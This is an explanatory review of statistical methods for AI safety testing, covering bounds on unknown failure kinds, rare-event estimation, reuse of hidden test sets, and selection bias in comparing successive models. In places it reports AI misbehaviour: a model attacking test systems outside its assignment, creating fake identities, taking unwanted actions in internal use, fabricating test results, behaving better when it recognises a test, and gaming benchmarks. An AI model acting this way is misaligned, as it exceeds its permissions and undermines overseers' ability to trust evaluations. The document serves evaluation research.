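Developers often keep testing until new failures become rare. An ordinary bound is unreliable if they recalculate it after every session and stop when it looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often developers check it.

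Their method resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. Each session multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(u − Z), where Z is 1 if a new kind appears and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the bet. While the true chance is at least u, the bets lose money or break even on average, so $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has dropped below u. With u = 1% and λ = 1, this takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and one new kind loses the bettor 99% of the money. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that the many discoveries early in testing don't delay the result too much.

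Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a model judge and a clustering algorithm had identified 538 kinds of failure. In 1,000 simulated rounds of testing, the 95% bound held throughout 97.3% of them. But it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, even though the chance of any failure was only about 15%. A version that relied on a cheaper, imperfect labeller for most sessions needed only 896 ground-truth labels but 8,943 sessions.

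The result depends strongly on what counts as a new kind of failure. Many failures that 20 broad categories would cover count as new under 538 narrow ones. As a practical alternative, Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it.

### OpenAI's test for novel misbehaviour

When OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, it also registered a hypothesis about failures outside its 20 categories. It predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.00286% or more, about one reply in 35,000. Williams and colleagues derived the threshold as follows:

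1. They assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds and allowed a total error of 5%, or 0.5% for each kind.
2. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.
3. They calculated the rate at which a kind would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times in about 700,000 replies. Such a kind would appear 20 times on average, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%.

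The audit found no new kinds of failure, which supports the hypothesis if the assumptions hold. The limit of 10 kinds matters little, because replacing it with the 1/p argument above raises the threshold only to about 0.0045%, provided that each reply shows at most one new kind.

The assumption of perfect recall matters much more. Ten cases among 700,000 replies are easy to miss, and an auditing model may classify them as unrelated or put them in an existing category. If the audit reliably detected only kinds of failure that appeared at least 100 times, the threshold would be 0.018%, more than six times as high. If it missed half of all new kinds regardless of how often they appeared, no threshold would give 95% confidence.

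The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it detected calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that the behaviour is relatively common. Even at its lower rate in GPT-5.2, calculator hacking would appear about 77 times in 700,000 replies. One success in one attempt is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%.

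The sample also left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with file attachments, so the result does not cover them. At a billion replies a day, a failure just below the threshold would still occur about 28,000 times daily in the traffic the result does cover.

### What a clean result proves

Kaur gives a formula for how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure finds the failure if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the model is acceptable. After n independent clean results, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

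[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ and q₀ are equal, this is 1 and the clean results provide no evidence about whether the model has the problem, even if the procedure has a high success rate. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the problem.

For example, the coding team could train ten copies of its agent to hide a failure, such as disabling a security check, and have reviewers who don't know about it examine each copy. The reviewers might find the failure in nine of the ten, and wrongly report it in one of ten copies known to be acceptable. In Kaur's illustration, which uses these rates (0.9 and 0.1), one review that finds nothing divides the odds of the failure by nine. If the team had considered the failure as likely as not, it would lower its probability from 50% to 10%.

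However, ten copies give only a rough estimate of q₁. Catching nine of the ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 55%, and at that rate a clean result would lower the probability only to 33%. The control may also be easier to catch than a natural failure, especially if the real agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

The number of independent trials is easy to overstate. If an expert tries 100 prompts and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts all 100 as one trial, because an independent trial would have to start over.

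A fixed set of prompts can provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. If failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely at the start, observing no failures in 520 prompts lowers the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

Under the formula, OpenAI's result also depends heavily on recall. Suppose exactly one new kind exists at the threshold rate and the audit never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then divides the odds by 200 if recall is perfect, but only by 2 if recall is 50%. OpenAI could measure recall by planting unfamiliar behaviours, with about ten examples of each. The audit would have to find all of 59 planted kinds to establish a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

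### Failures too rare for any ordinary sample

Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Showing by direct sampling that a failure is no more common than that would take about 30 million conversations without such a failure. Researchers are developing methods that need far fewer conversations, but someone must be able to define the failure first.

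Most of these methods make the failure more common during testing and then correct for the increase. In importance sampling, researchers sample replies from an altered model and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

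In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activations so that it complies with harmful requests more often. This let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. They also showed why a single reply to each request can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Some of that increase could come from the judge's errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies would flag 63% of requests at least once over that many attempts.

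Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead change the model's weights and need no initial examples of the failure. They tested events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but they chose events whose probabilities they could verify, and the largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

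Another approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to judge which partly written replies are likely to end in failure, and repeatedly shift computing towards those replies.

Those methods need access to the model's internals, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only its replies. It breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of 0.1%. The researchers applied the method to excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution,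 and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also varies the prompts. Its method learns which inputs are most likely to cause errors, tests those inputs more often, and corrects for the oversampling. It estimated error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate, and found that error rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with over 99.9% accuracy.

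The coding team can use these methods to estimate how often its agent deletes a customer's files, but not to find out whether the agent does something nobody has thought of. For unknown failures, the team still depends on ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

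## Scoring repeatedly on a hidden test set

Developers usually count failures in a confirmation set more than once. If the coding team revises its codebook after the first count, the set is no longer independent of the new codebook. The same problem arises if the team keeps the codebook fixed but runs each new version of the agent on the same hidden scenarios and keeps the changes that lower the failure rate. After enough rounds, the team has fitted its codebook or its agent to the hidden set, even if nobody has read any of it.

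An entrant can raise a score on a hidden test set by combining lucky guesses. In a contest with 500 hidden yes-or-no answers, an entrant could submit 100 lists of random guesses, learn each list's score, and keep the 50 or so that scored above half. By luck, those lists would be right on about 51.8% of the items. A majority vote of them on each item would be right on about 60% of the hidden items but only 50% of any others. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this a boosting attack and prove that the inflation in score can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

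Analysts can overfit to a hidden test set by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, all with random attributes and random labels. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on the hidden examples, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

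### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed putting the hidden set behind a program that limits what each answer reveals. They call this a reusable holdout. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a discovery set that the analyst can read freely, a hidden set, a threshold and a budget. When the analyst asks for the rate of a failure category, Thresholdout takes these steps:

1. It calculates the rate in both sets.
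2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two rates.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the discovery rate, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, Thresholdout returns the hidden rate plus some noise, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

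Suppose the coding team sets a threshold of 1 percentage point and a budget of ten, then asks for the rate of fabricated test results, which is 6.4% in the discovery set and 4.6% in the hidden set. If noise raises the threshold to 1.3 points, the 1.8-point difference still exceeds it, so Thresholdout adds noise to the hidden rate, returns perhaps 4.8%, and reduces the budget to nine. If the team then asks about ignored instructions, with rates of 3.0% and 2.6%, it will probably get back the discovery rate of 3.0% and keep its budget of nine.

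The noise hides the influence of individual transcripts. In a set of 500, relabelling one transcript changes the exact rate by 0.2 percentage points. With enough noise, the team would be almost as likely to see the same answers if someone replaced any one transcript, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees only such answers is unlikely to find a question on which the hidden set is misleading. A fixed rule such as rounding can't fully replace the noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any answering method without randomness fail after roughly n queries, where n is the number of data points. Efficient methods that use randomness can handle about n² queries.

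Thresholdout guarantees that, with a chosen probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true rate. This holds until B of the discovery rates have been wrong by more than τ/2, where B is the budget. The hidden set needs to grow only slowly with the number of queries, so the team can make a great many queries if its discovery rates are mostly accurate.

But the guarantee requires an enormous hidden set. For 100 queries, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 55 million transcripts. Collecting a new confirmation set for every query would take only about 166,000 in total. Thresholdout needs fewer transcripts than new sets when there are far more queries. For a million queries, it needs about 112 million, compared with 3.5 billion for new sets.

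Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting. They set the threshold at 4 points and the noise at 1 point, about eight times and twice the standard error for 10,000 examples. For a 5% failure rate in 500 transcripts, the same multiples would be 7.8 and 1.9 points. Thresholdout would then probably return the discovery rate of 6.4% even if the failure never occurred in the hidden set. The team could reduce both but would lose protection. Thresholdout is therefore a poor fit for rare failures in a set of this size.

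A one-sided version could use less of the budget, because it would draw on it only when the hidden failure rate is clearly above the discovery rate. In that case the discovery rate understates how often the model fails, which is usually the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning contests, where a leaderboard needs to show only each team's best score. The Ladder stores the lowest error rate so far. If a new submission improves on that rate by more than a set step, it releases the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 5 percentage points, the released rate can fall only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden set.

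A second version adjusts the step automatically by requiring a submission to beat the record by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a contest on the website Kaggle, and the rankings were very close to the official ones.

The coding team could use the self-adjusting version of the Ladder while improving its agent. Suppose the best agent fabricates results in 30 of 500 hidden scenarios, each run once. A new agent stops fabricating in 12 of these but starts in six others, so its rate is 4.8%. The 1.2-point improvement is larger than its standard error of 0.85, so the Ladder reports the new rate. The next agent stops fabricating in five scenarios and starts in three. The 0.4-point improvement is smaller than its standard error of 0.57, so the Ladder still reports 4.8%.

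This rule is too lenient when failures are rare, because it relies on a normal approximation that Blum and Hardt warn is poor for error rates near zero. If the best version fails in five of 500 scenarios, a version that fixes two of those failures and adds none would count as the new best. But if each of the two changed outcomes was equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, both would be fixes a quarter of the time.

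The Ladder also doesn't show when a new version is worse. If fabrication doubles, the displayed rate stays the same. That is acceptable in a contest, but a safety team needs to know about the increase.

Exact scores are much easier to exploit. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a simulation in which an attacker made 8,000 queries to a hidden set of 200 items. With exact scores, the attacker overfitted the set in all 20 runs. The Ladder, rounded scores, and scoring on fresh subsamples each prevented this in every run. Even with exact scores, the attack never succeeded when the set had 3,200 items or more.

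A hidden test set can offer less protection when several teams share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts using it. A developer whose teams pool their results should therefore give them one shared record.

### Overfitting in practice

These theories allow for the worst possible sequence of queries, and ordinary machine-learning research has shown much less overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on new versions of two test sets that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Later researchers attribute the drop mainly to differences between the old and new images. Also in 2019, Roelofs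 and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) report similar results for tuning in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 image and text classifiers, choosing the training settings by accuracy on either the test set or separate data. Using the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on a small text benchmark. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings hardly changed, and the best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When only one model was tuned this way, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases.

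Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. They acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs and found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of them.

Stable rankings are less reassuring in safety evaluations, because a decision to release a model often depends on the failure rate itself. An error of 1 point hardly matters when accuracy is 70%, but it would make a 2% failure rate look like 1%.

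### Short descriptions

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that reusing a test set does little harm because successful strategies are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the resulting strategy is often a brief list of familiar choices, which can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

The argument rests on a description-length bound. Suppose the hidden set can influence a codebook only through a message, and that the message must be one of M possibilities fixed in advance. Each message leads to one codebook, so at most M codebooks can result, and the hidden set has no effect on which codebooks are on that list. Applying a standard bound for averages to all M at once shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every measured rate is within

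√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the true one. Each yes-or-no answer doubles M, which adds only 0.69 to the logarithm. The bound resembles Russo and Zou's, but it counts possible messages instead of measuring mutual information.

Bertran and colleagues also use a sharper version for rates far from 50%. The table shows it applied to 23 fabrication cases in 500 independent hidden transcripts. The team receives the feedback in the first column, then finalizes its codebook before learning the rate.

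| Feedback before the final count | Possible messages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.5% to 7.6% |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, at most two of them "no" | 56 | 1.8% to 9.2% |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 1.5% to 10.2% |
| Ten yes-or-no answers for each of 20 categories | 2²⁰⁰ | 0.0% to 36% |

The second row is for SparseValidate, another algorithm from Dwork and colleagues. The team might ask the program whether the discovery and hidden rates are within 2 points of each other, and the program would stop answering after the second "no". Reusing the set this way is better than dividing it into ten single-use sets of 50 transcripts. With only 50 transcripts, the same formula would give an interval of about 0.4% to 17% around a rate of 4.6%.

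To test their explanation, Bertran and colleagues had a Claude Opus agent develop models for eight tasks, such as classifying images and predicting text. The agent could see its scores on a validation set but not the examples. A second copy summarised the agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data. The third copy's model came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, the first agent was told only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well as it had with numerical scores.

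They also encouraged agents to overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. The validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Attempts to reproduce the results from 128-token summaries failed at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64.

The experiments are stronger evidence for the explanation than for any particular error bar. The formal bound counts every possible string of tokens, so for a 32-token summary it is about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. The one-bit experiment gave tighter bounds of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks.

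None of the tasks involved counting safety failures, and a codebook with 20 definitions and many exceptions is much longer than 32 tokens. The coding team could still run a similar test: give a new model a one-sentence description of each category, have it write the full rules, and recount the failures using those rules. If the rate of fabrication changed sharply, the original rules might depend on details of the transcripts the team had seen, or the short description might have left out something important.

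### Feedback on several criteria

Safety teams usually want a rate for every category, but reporting all of these rates can make a hidden test set unreliable after far fewer submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show why the Ladder's protection weakens in this setting in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* When there is only one score, the feedback changes only if a submission sets a record. With several criteria, users may weight them differently, so a version that is mediocre overall may be the best under some weighting. Many more submissions can then set a record and reveal something about the hidden data.

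Allouah and Duchi prove that, if users can weight the criteria however they like, the amount of hidden data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. This is as much data as the evaluator would need to answer k arbitrary queries accurately, and the number of criteria needed to reach it grows only in proportion to log k. The evaluator can't avoid the problem by revealing only the name of the best model.

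A deliberate attack on four language-model benchmarks demonstrated the weakness. The attacker created thousands of random routers, each of which sent some questions to one model and the rest to another, then combined the successful ones by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier router was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

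| Feedback | Error in the best score (90th percentile) | Combined router falsely ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall records only | 4.1 points | 49% of trials |
| Scores by criterion | 8.4 points | 95% of trials |

The combined router never ranked first on held-out questions. But the attacker was trying to fool the benchmark and used as many as 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

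Repeated scoring is much less of a problem if users compare models on one category at a time. Suppose all 20 of the coding team's categories start at 6% or less, and the program announces a record only when a rate falls by at least 1 percentage point. Each category can then set at most six records, or 120 in total. Some of those records would still be due to luck, because a 1-point change in 500 transcripts is only about one standard error. A team that wants an overall severity score should fix the score's weights before the first query, so that users can't keep trying new ones.

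### Error budgets for self-improving agents

An agent that rewrites its own prompts or code may query the same test set hundreds of times. Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method in which the agent sees only which of its changes the evaluator accepted. A change passes if it fixes significantly more test items than it breaks, according to the same coin-toss calculation used in Chen and Li's audit.

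REUSE sets the significance level by counting every series of earlier decisions that could have led to the current comparison. If the agent proposes K changes per round and REUSE has accepted p of them before round t, each comparison gets an error budget of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an accepted change. The budgets for all possible comparisons add up to at most α. With α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement.

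The researchers tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times and checked accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for accepting changes | Test items | Real improvement | False improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2,000 | 7.0 points | 75 |
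| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 2.4 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.0 points | 0 |
| Highest score | 10,000 | 7.2 points | 71 |
| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 6.9 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.2 points | 0 |

REUSE did better than Bonferroni on the smaller set partly because it uses more of its error budget early, when large improvements are available. The experiment used a single classification task with about 7 points to gain. Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work.

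Reductions in rare failures would be much harder to confirm. Suppose the coding team tests one change per round and uses half of each error budget for the test and half for estimating the size of the improvement. In the first round, a change that breaks nothing has to fix at least eight scenarios to pass. In the tenth round, after two accepted changes, it has to fix 21. If the agent fabricates results in 6% of 500 scenarios, that is 21 of 30 failures. If the rate is 1%, there are only about five failures, so even a change that fixed them all would not pass in the first round.

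*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead requires evaluators to freeze each change before collecting a new sample to test it. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, accepting a complete fix in the tenth round would take about 2,100 scenarios with a reused set. Ten new sets, with the error budget divided equally among them, would need about 900 scenarios each, or 9,000 in total. But the reused set would require about 23,000 runs of the agent over the ten rounds, compared with 18,000 for the new sets. New sets are therefore the better choice for a team that can generate scenarios automatically, while a team that depends on experts to write them has more reason to reuse a hidden set.

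## Comparing successive models on earlier failures

Developers often collect the scenarios in which their current model misbehaved, run the next model on them, and report how many it handles correctly. This test is biased in favor of the next model, which will usually look safer even if it isn't. The bias is present from the first use, whereas a hidden test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it.

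### Why the next model looks safer

Suppose the coding team's agent fails in some way in 10% of runs, and that some scenarios are much riskier than others. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe how a probability varies from case to case, can represent this variation. With parameters 0.2 and 1.8, the average failure chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.8), or 10%. Half the scenarios have a failure chance below about 1.5%, and about one in 20 has a chance above 50%.

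If the team runs 200 scenarios once each, about 20 will fail, and the team keeps those 20 as a test for the next agent. The old agent's recorded failure rate on them is 100% because the team chose scenarios it had failed, but it would fail only about 40% of them on a rerun. A scenario with failure chance p enters the test with probability p and fails again with probability p, so the expected failure rate on a rerun is the average of p² (0.04) divided by the average of p (0.10). The rate drops because many of the 20 were scenarios that the agent usually handles well and happened to fail once, an effect called regression to the mean.

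A successor identical to the old agent would also fail in 40% of the kept scenarios, so the failure rate would seem to have dropped from 100% to 40%. The team can remove that error by rerunning the old agent, but not the error that arises when the successor fails in scenarios the team didn't keep.

| Agent | Failure rate, all scenarios | Failure rate, 20 kept scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, original run | 10% | 100% |
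| Old agent, rerun | 10% | 40% |
| Identical successor | 10% | 40% |
| Successor with half the failure chance in every scenario | 5% | 20% |
| Equally unsafe successor with unrelated weaknesses | 10% | 10% |

The last agent is no safer than the old one but scores 30 points better, even when compared with the rerun. It also scores better than the successor that is twice as safe as the old one.

The test also leaves out most of the old agent's future failures. The 180 scenarios that the old agent passed have an average failure chance of 6.7%, so they would produce about 12 of the 20 failures expected in a complete rerun. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies ways to find prompts that can fail but have no recorded failures, for example by checking whether they resemble prompts that have failed.

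Running each scenario more times before choosing which to use reduces the regression. A scenario that failed five times out of five would fail again about 74% of the time. But a successor with unrelated weaknesses would still fail in only 10% of the chosen scenarios, so the extra runs would make the comparison with the old agent more misleading.

### Evidence from filtered benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability. Developers often make these tests harder by removing questions that current models answer correctly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 models in turn. The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering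 with the strongest model. The model used as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering, partly because their scores had converged near chance. The filtered sets contained more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. A safety team may have the same problem, because a judge's false alarms put scenarios into the test just as real failures do. If the judge doesn't repeat its mistake on the successor, the successor appears to have improved. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering model to measure how hard the filtered set is. Their models were tiny by current standards, but newer work has found the same penalty.

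*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models on a panel can answer. Each model votes by passing or failing a question, and its vote matters only when the other votes leave the question on the borderline. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model passes, so voting can never raise a model's own score. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on a panel of eight and by 0.39 on a panel of 96. When a test is made from one model's failures, that model is the whole panel and its vote decides every item.

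Li also scored the same models on their answers to reworded versions of the tasks. These answers had not been used for voting, and the penalty was about a third as large. The ratio is the same in the coding example, where the old agent's rate on the kept scenarios is 90 points above its true rate in the original run and 30 points above it in the rerun.

How much of that remaining gap is misleading depends on how many weaknesses the successor shares with the old agent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models groups of four similar prompts. In groups where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of all failed runs. It would have been 43% if each model had failed on a random prompt. Models from the same developer may share more weaknesses. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, chose its items with a panel from five model families,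 then checked how each family scored on items chosen without that family. Meta's models gained 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, but OpenAI's and Google's hardly changed.

A successor will therefore usually fall between the identical agent and the unrelated one. If the two agents' failure chances have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, an equally unsafe successor will fail in 25% of the kept scenarios, still 15 percentage points below the old agent's rate on the rerun.

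Writing new versions of the failed scenarios doesn't solve the problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a leading model that failed one prompt was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points more likely to fail similar prompts, so the old model would pass most of the new versions too. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used fresh items from five kinds of problem, which the researchers had kept because models failed earlier examples. The paper warns that fresh items do not undo that selection, and limits its results to those five kinds.

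Milder selection does less harm. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) kept 1,696 of 2,665 questions, dropping only those that all seven models on its panel had answered correctly. When the researchers selected questions using six of the models and tested the seventh, mid-ability models scored within about three points of what the panel's average would suggest. At the other extreme, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could get only 20.4% right from the answer options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5%, though its greater overall ability probably explains some of the gap.

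### OpenAI's difficult prompts

OpenAI collected the Challenging Prompts, a safety test, from earlier models' failures. Error rates on these prompts don't reflect ordinary use, but they might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

Williams and colleagues tested whether difficult prompts predict how the real rates of nine kinds of disallowed content change across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of these cases, while simulated replies to a representative sample of conversations predicted it in 12.

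Three of the six misses were in the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts there, so the test showed a tie, which counted as wrong. Without those cases, the score is seven out of ten for the difficult prompts and nine out of ten for the simulation. The difference is then much smaller, but a test on which every model scores zero also cannot detect change.

The difficult prompts did not consistently favour the newer model. GPT-5.1 scored as less safe than GPT-5 on them in all eight of the other categories, and GPT-5.2 scored as safer than GPT-5.1 in all eight. In real use, the failure rate rose in only four of those categories with GPT-5.1 and fell in five with GPT-5.2. The prompts may have mostly measured how strict each model was in general. They may also have come largely from the failures of models older than GPT-5, in which case neither model in a comparison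 would have had the disadvantage that the old agent had in the coding example.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two methods also differed in their graders, number of prompts and test environment. The simulation used the same graders as the measurement of real traffic, while the difficult-prompt scores came from OpenAI's system cards, and OpenAI had to rescore GPT-5 after changing its graders. The 13 cases also come from only three releases, so they are not independent. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers could take one pool of conversations, pick out those in which the old model failed, and use the same graders to compare both models on the selected conversations and on the whole pool.

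### Tests made from incidents

Incidents during real use are a natural source of tests because they reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, changed the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions.

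OpenAI then replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model may not repeat its original action in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect.

A replay can show that a safeguard stops a known kind of action when the model attempts it again, but a replay with no failures is weak evidence that the model has become less likely to attempt it. If each incident has a 40% chance of recurring, a replay of five incidents will produce no failures about 8% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything, and a replay of three will produce none about 22% of the time.

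The old safeguards should be tested in the replay too. Suppose they stop half of all unwanted actions, more or less at random, and the team collects only the incidents they missed. Their recorded success rate on that collection is zero, but they would stop about half of the actions in a replay. New safeguards that were no better would also stop about half, which would look like a large improvement over zero. A team should therefore replay each incident several times under both versions and report how often the model attempted the action and how many attempts each version stopped. OpenAI published neither number. It did report seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, which is useful evidence because that work was not chosen for its earlier failures.

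OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a test that the company developed after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives the model extremely hard security exercises and records whether it attacks parts of the test system outside its assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the rates as 48% and 0%.

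The result is encouraging, but OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest exercises and cautions that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks. The company also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on matched tasks. The improvement thus appears in ordinary work too, although flags there fell by about half rather than to zero. Selection might account for some of the difference between the two results, but the tests also measure different behaviour.

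OpenAI acknowledges the selection effect in its jailbreak tests. Automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the company expected those models to do worse than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data for Astra. This helps to show that Astra did not just learn to resist particular attackers, but it doesn't make the comparison with the earlier models fair.

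A test based on past incidents can also miss a new model's own failures. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket, notes that the same system card describes independent tests in which Astra overstepped in other ways, such as creating fake identities.

### Improvement, training and leaks

Even when a team has rerun the old model, the new one may fail less often on known scenarios because it improved generally, because its developers trained it on the known failures, or because the test items leaked into its training data. Training on known failures is a sensible way to fix them, but the improvement may not carry over to scenarios that nobody has collected.

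In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues distinguish "benchleaking", in which the test items themselves enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise for a benchmark without using its items. They gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a question from a public benchmark and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval along with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

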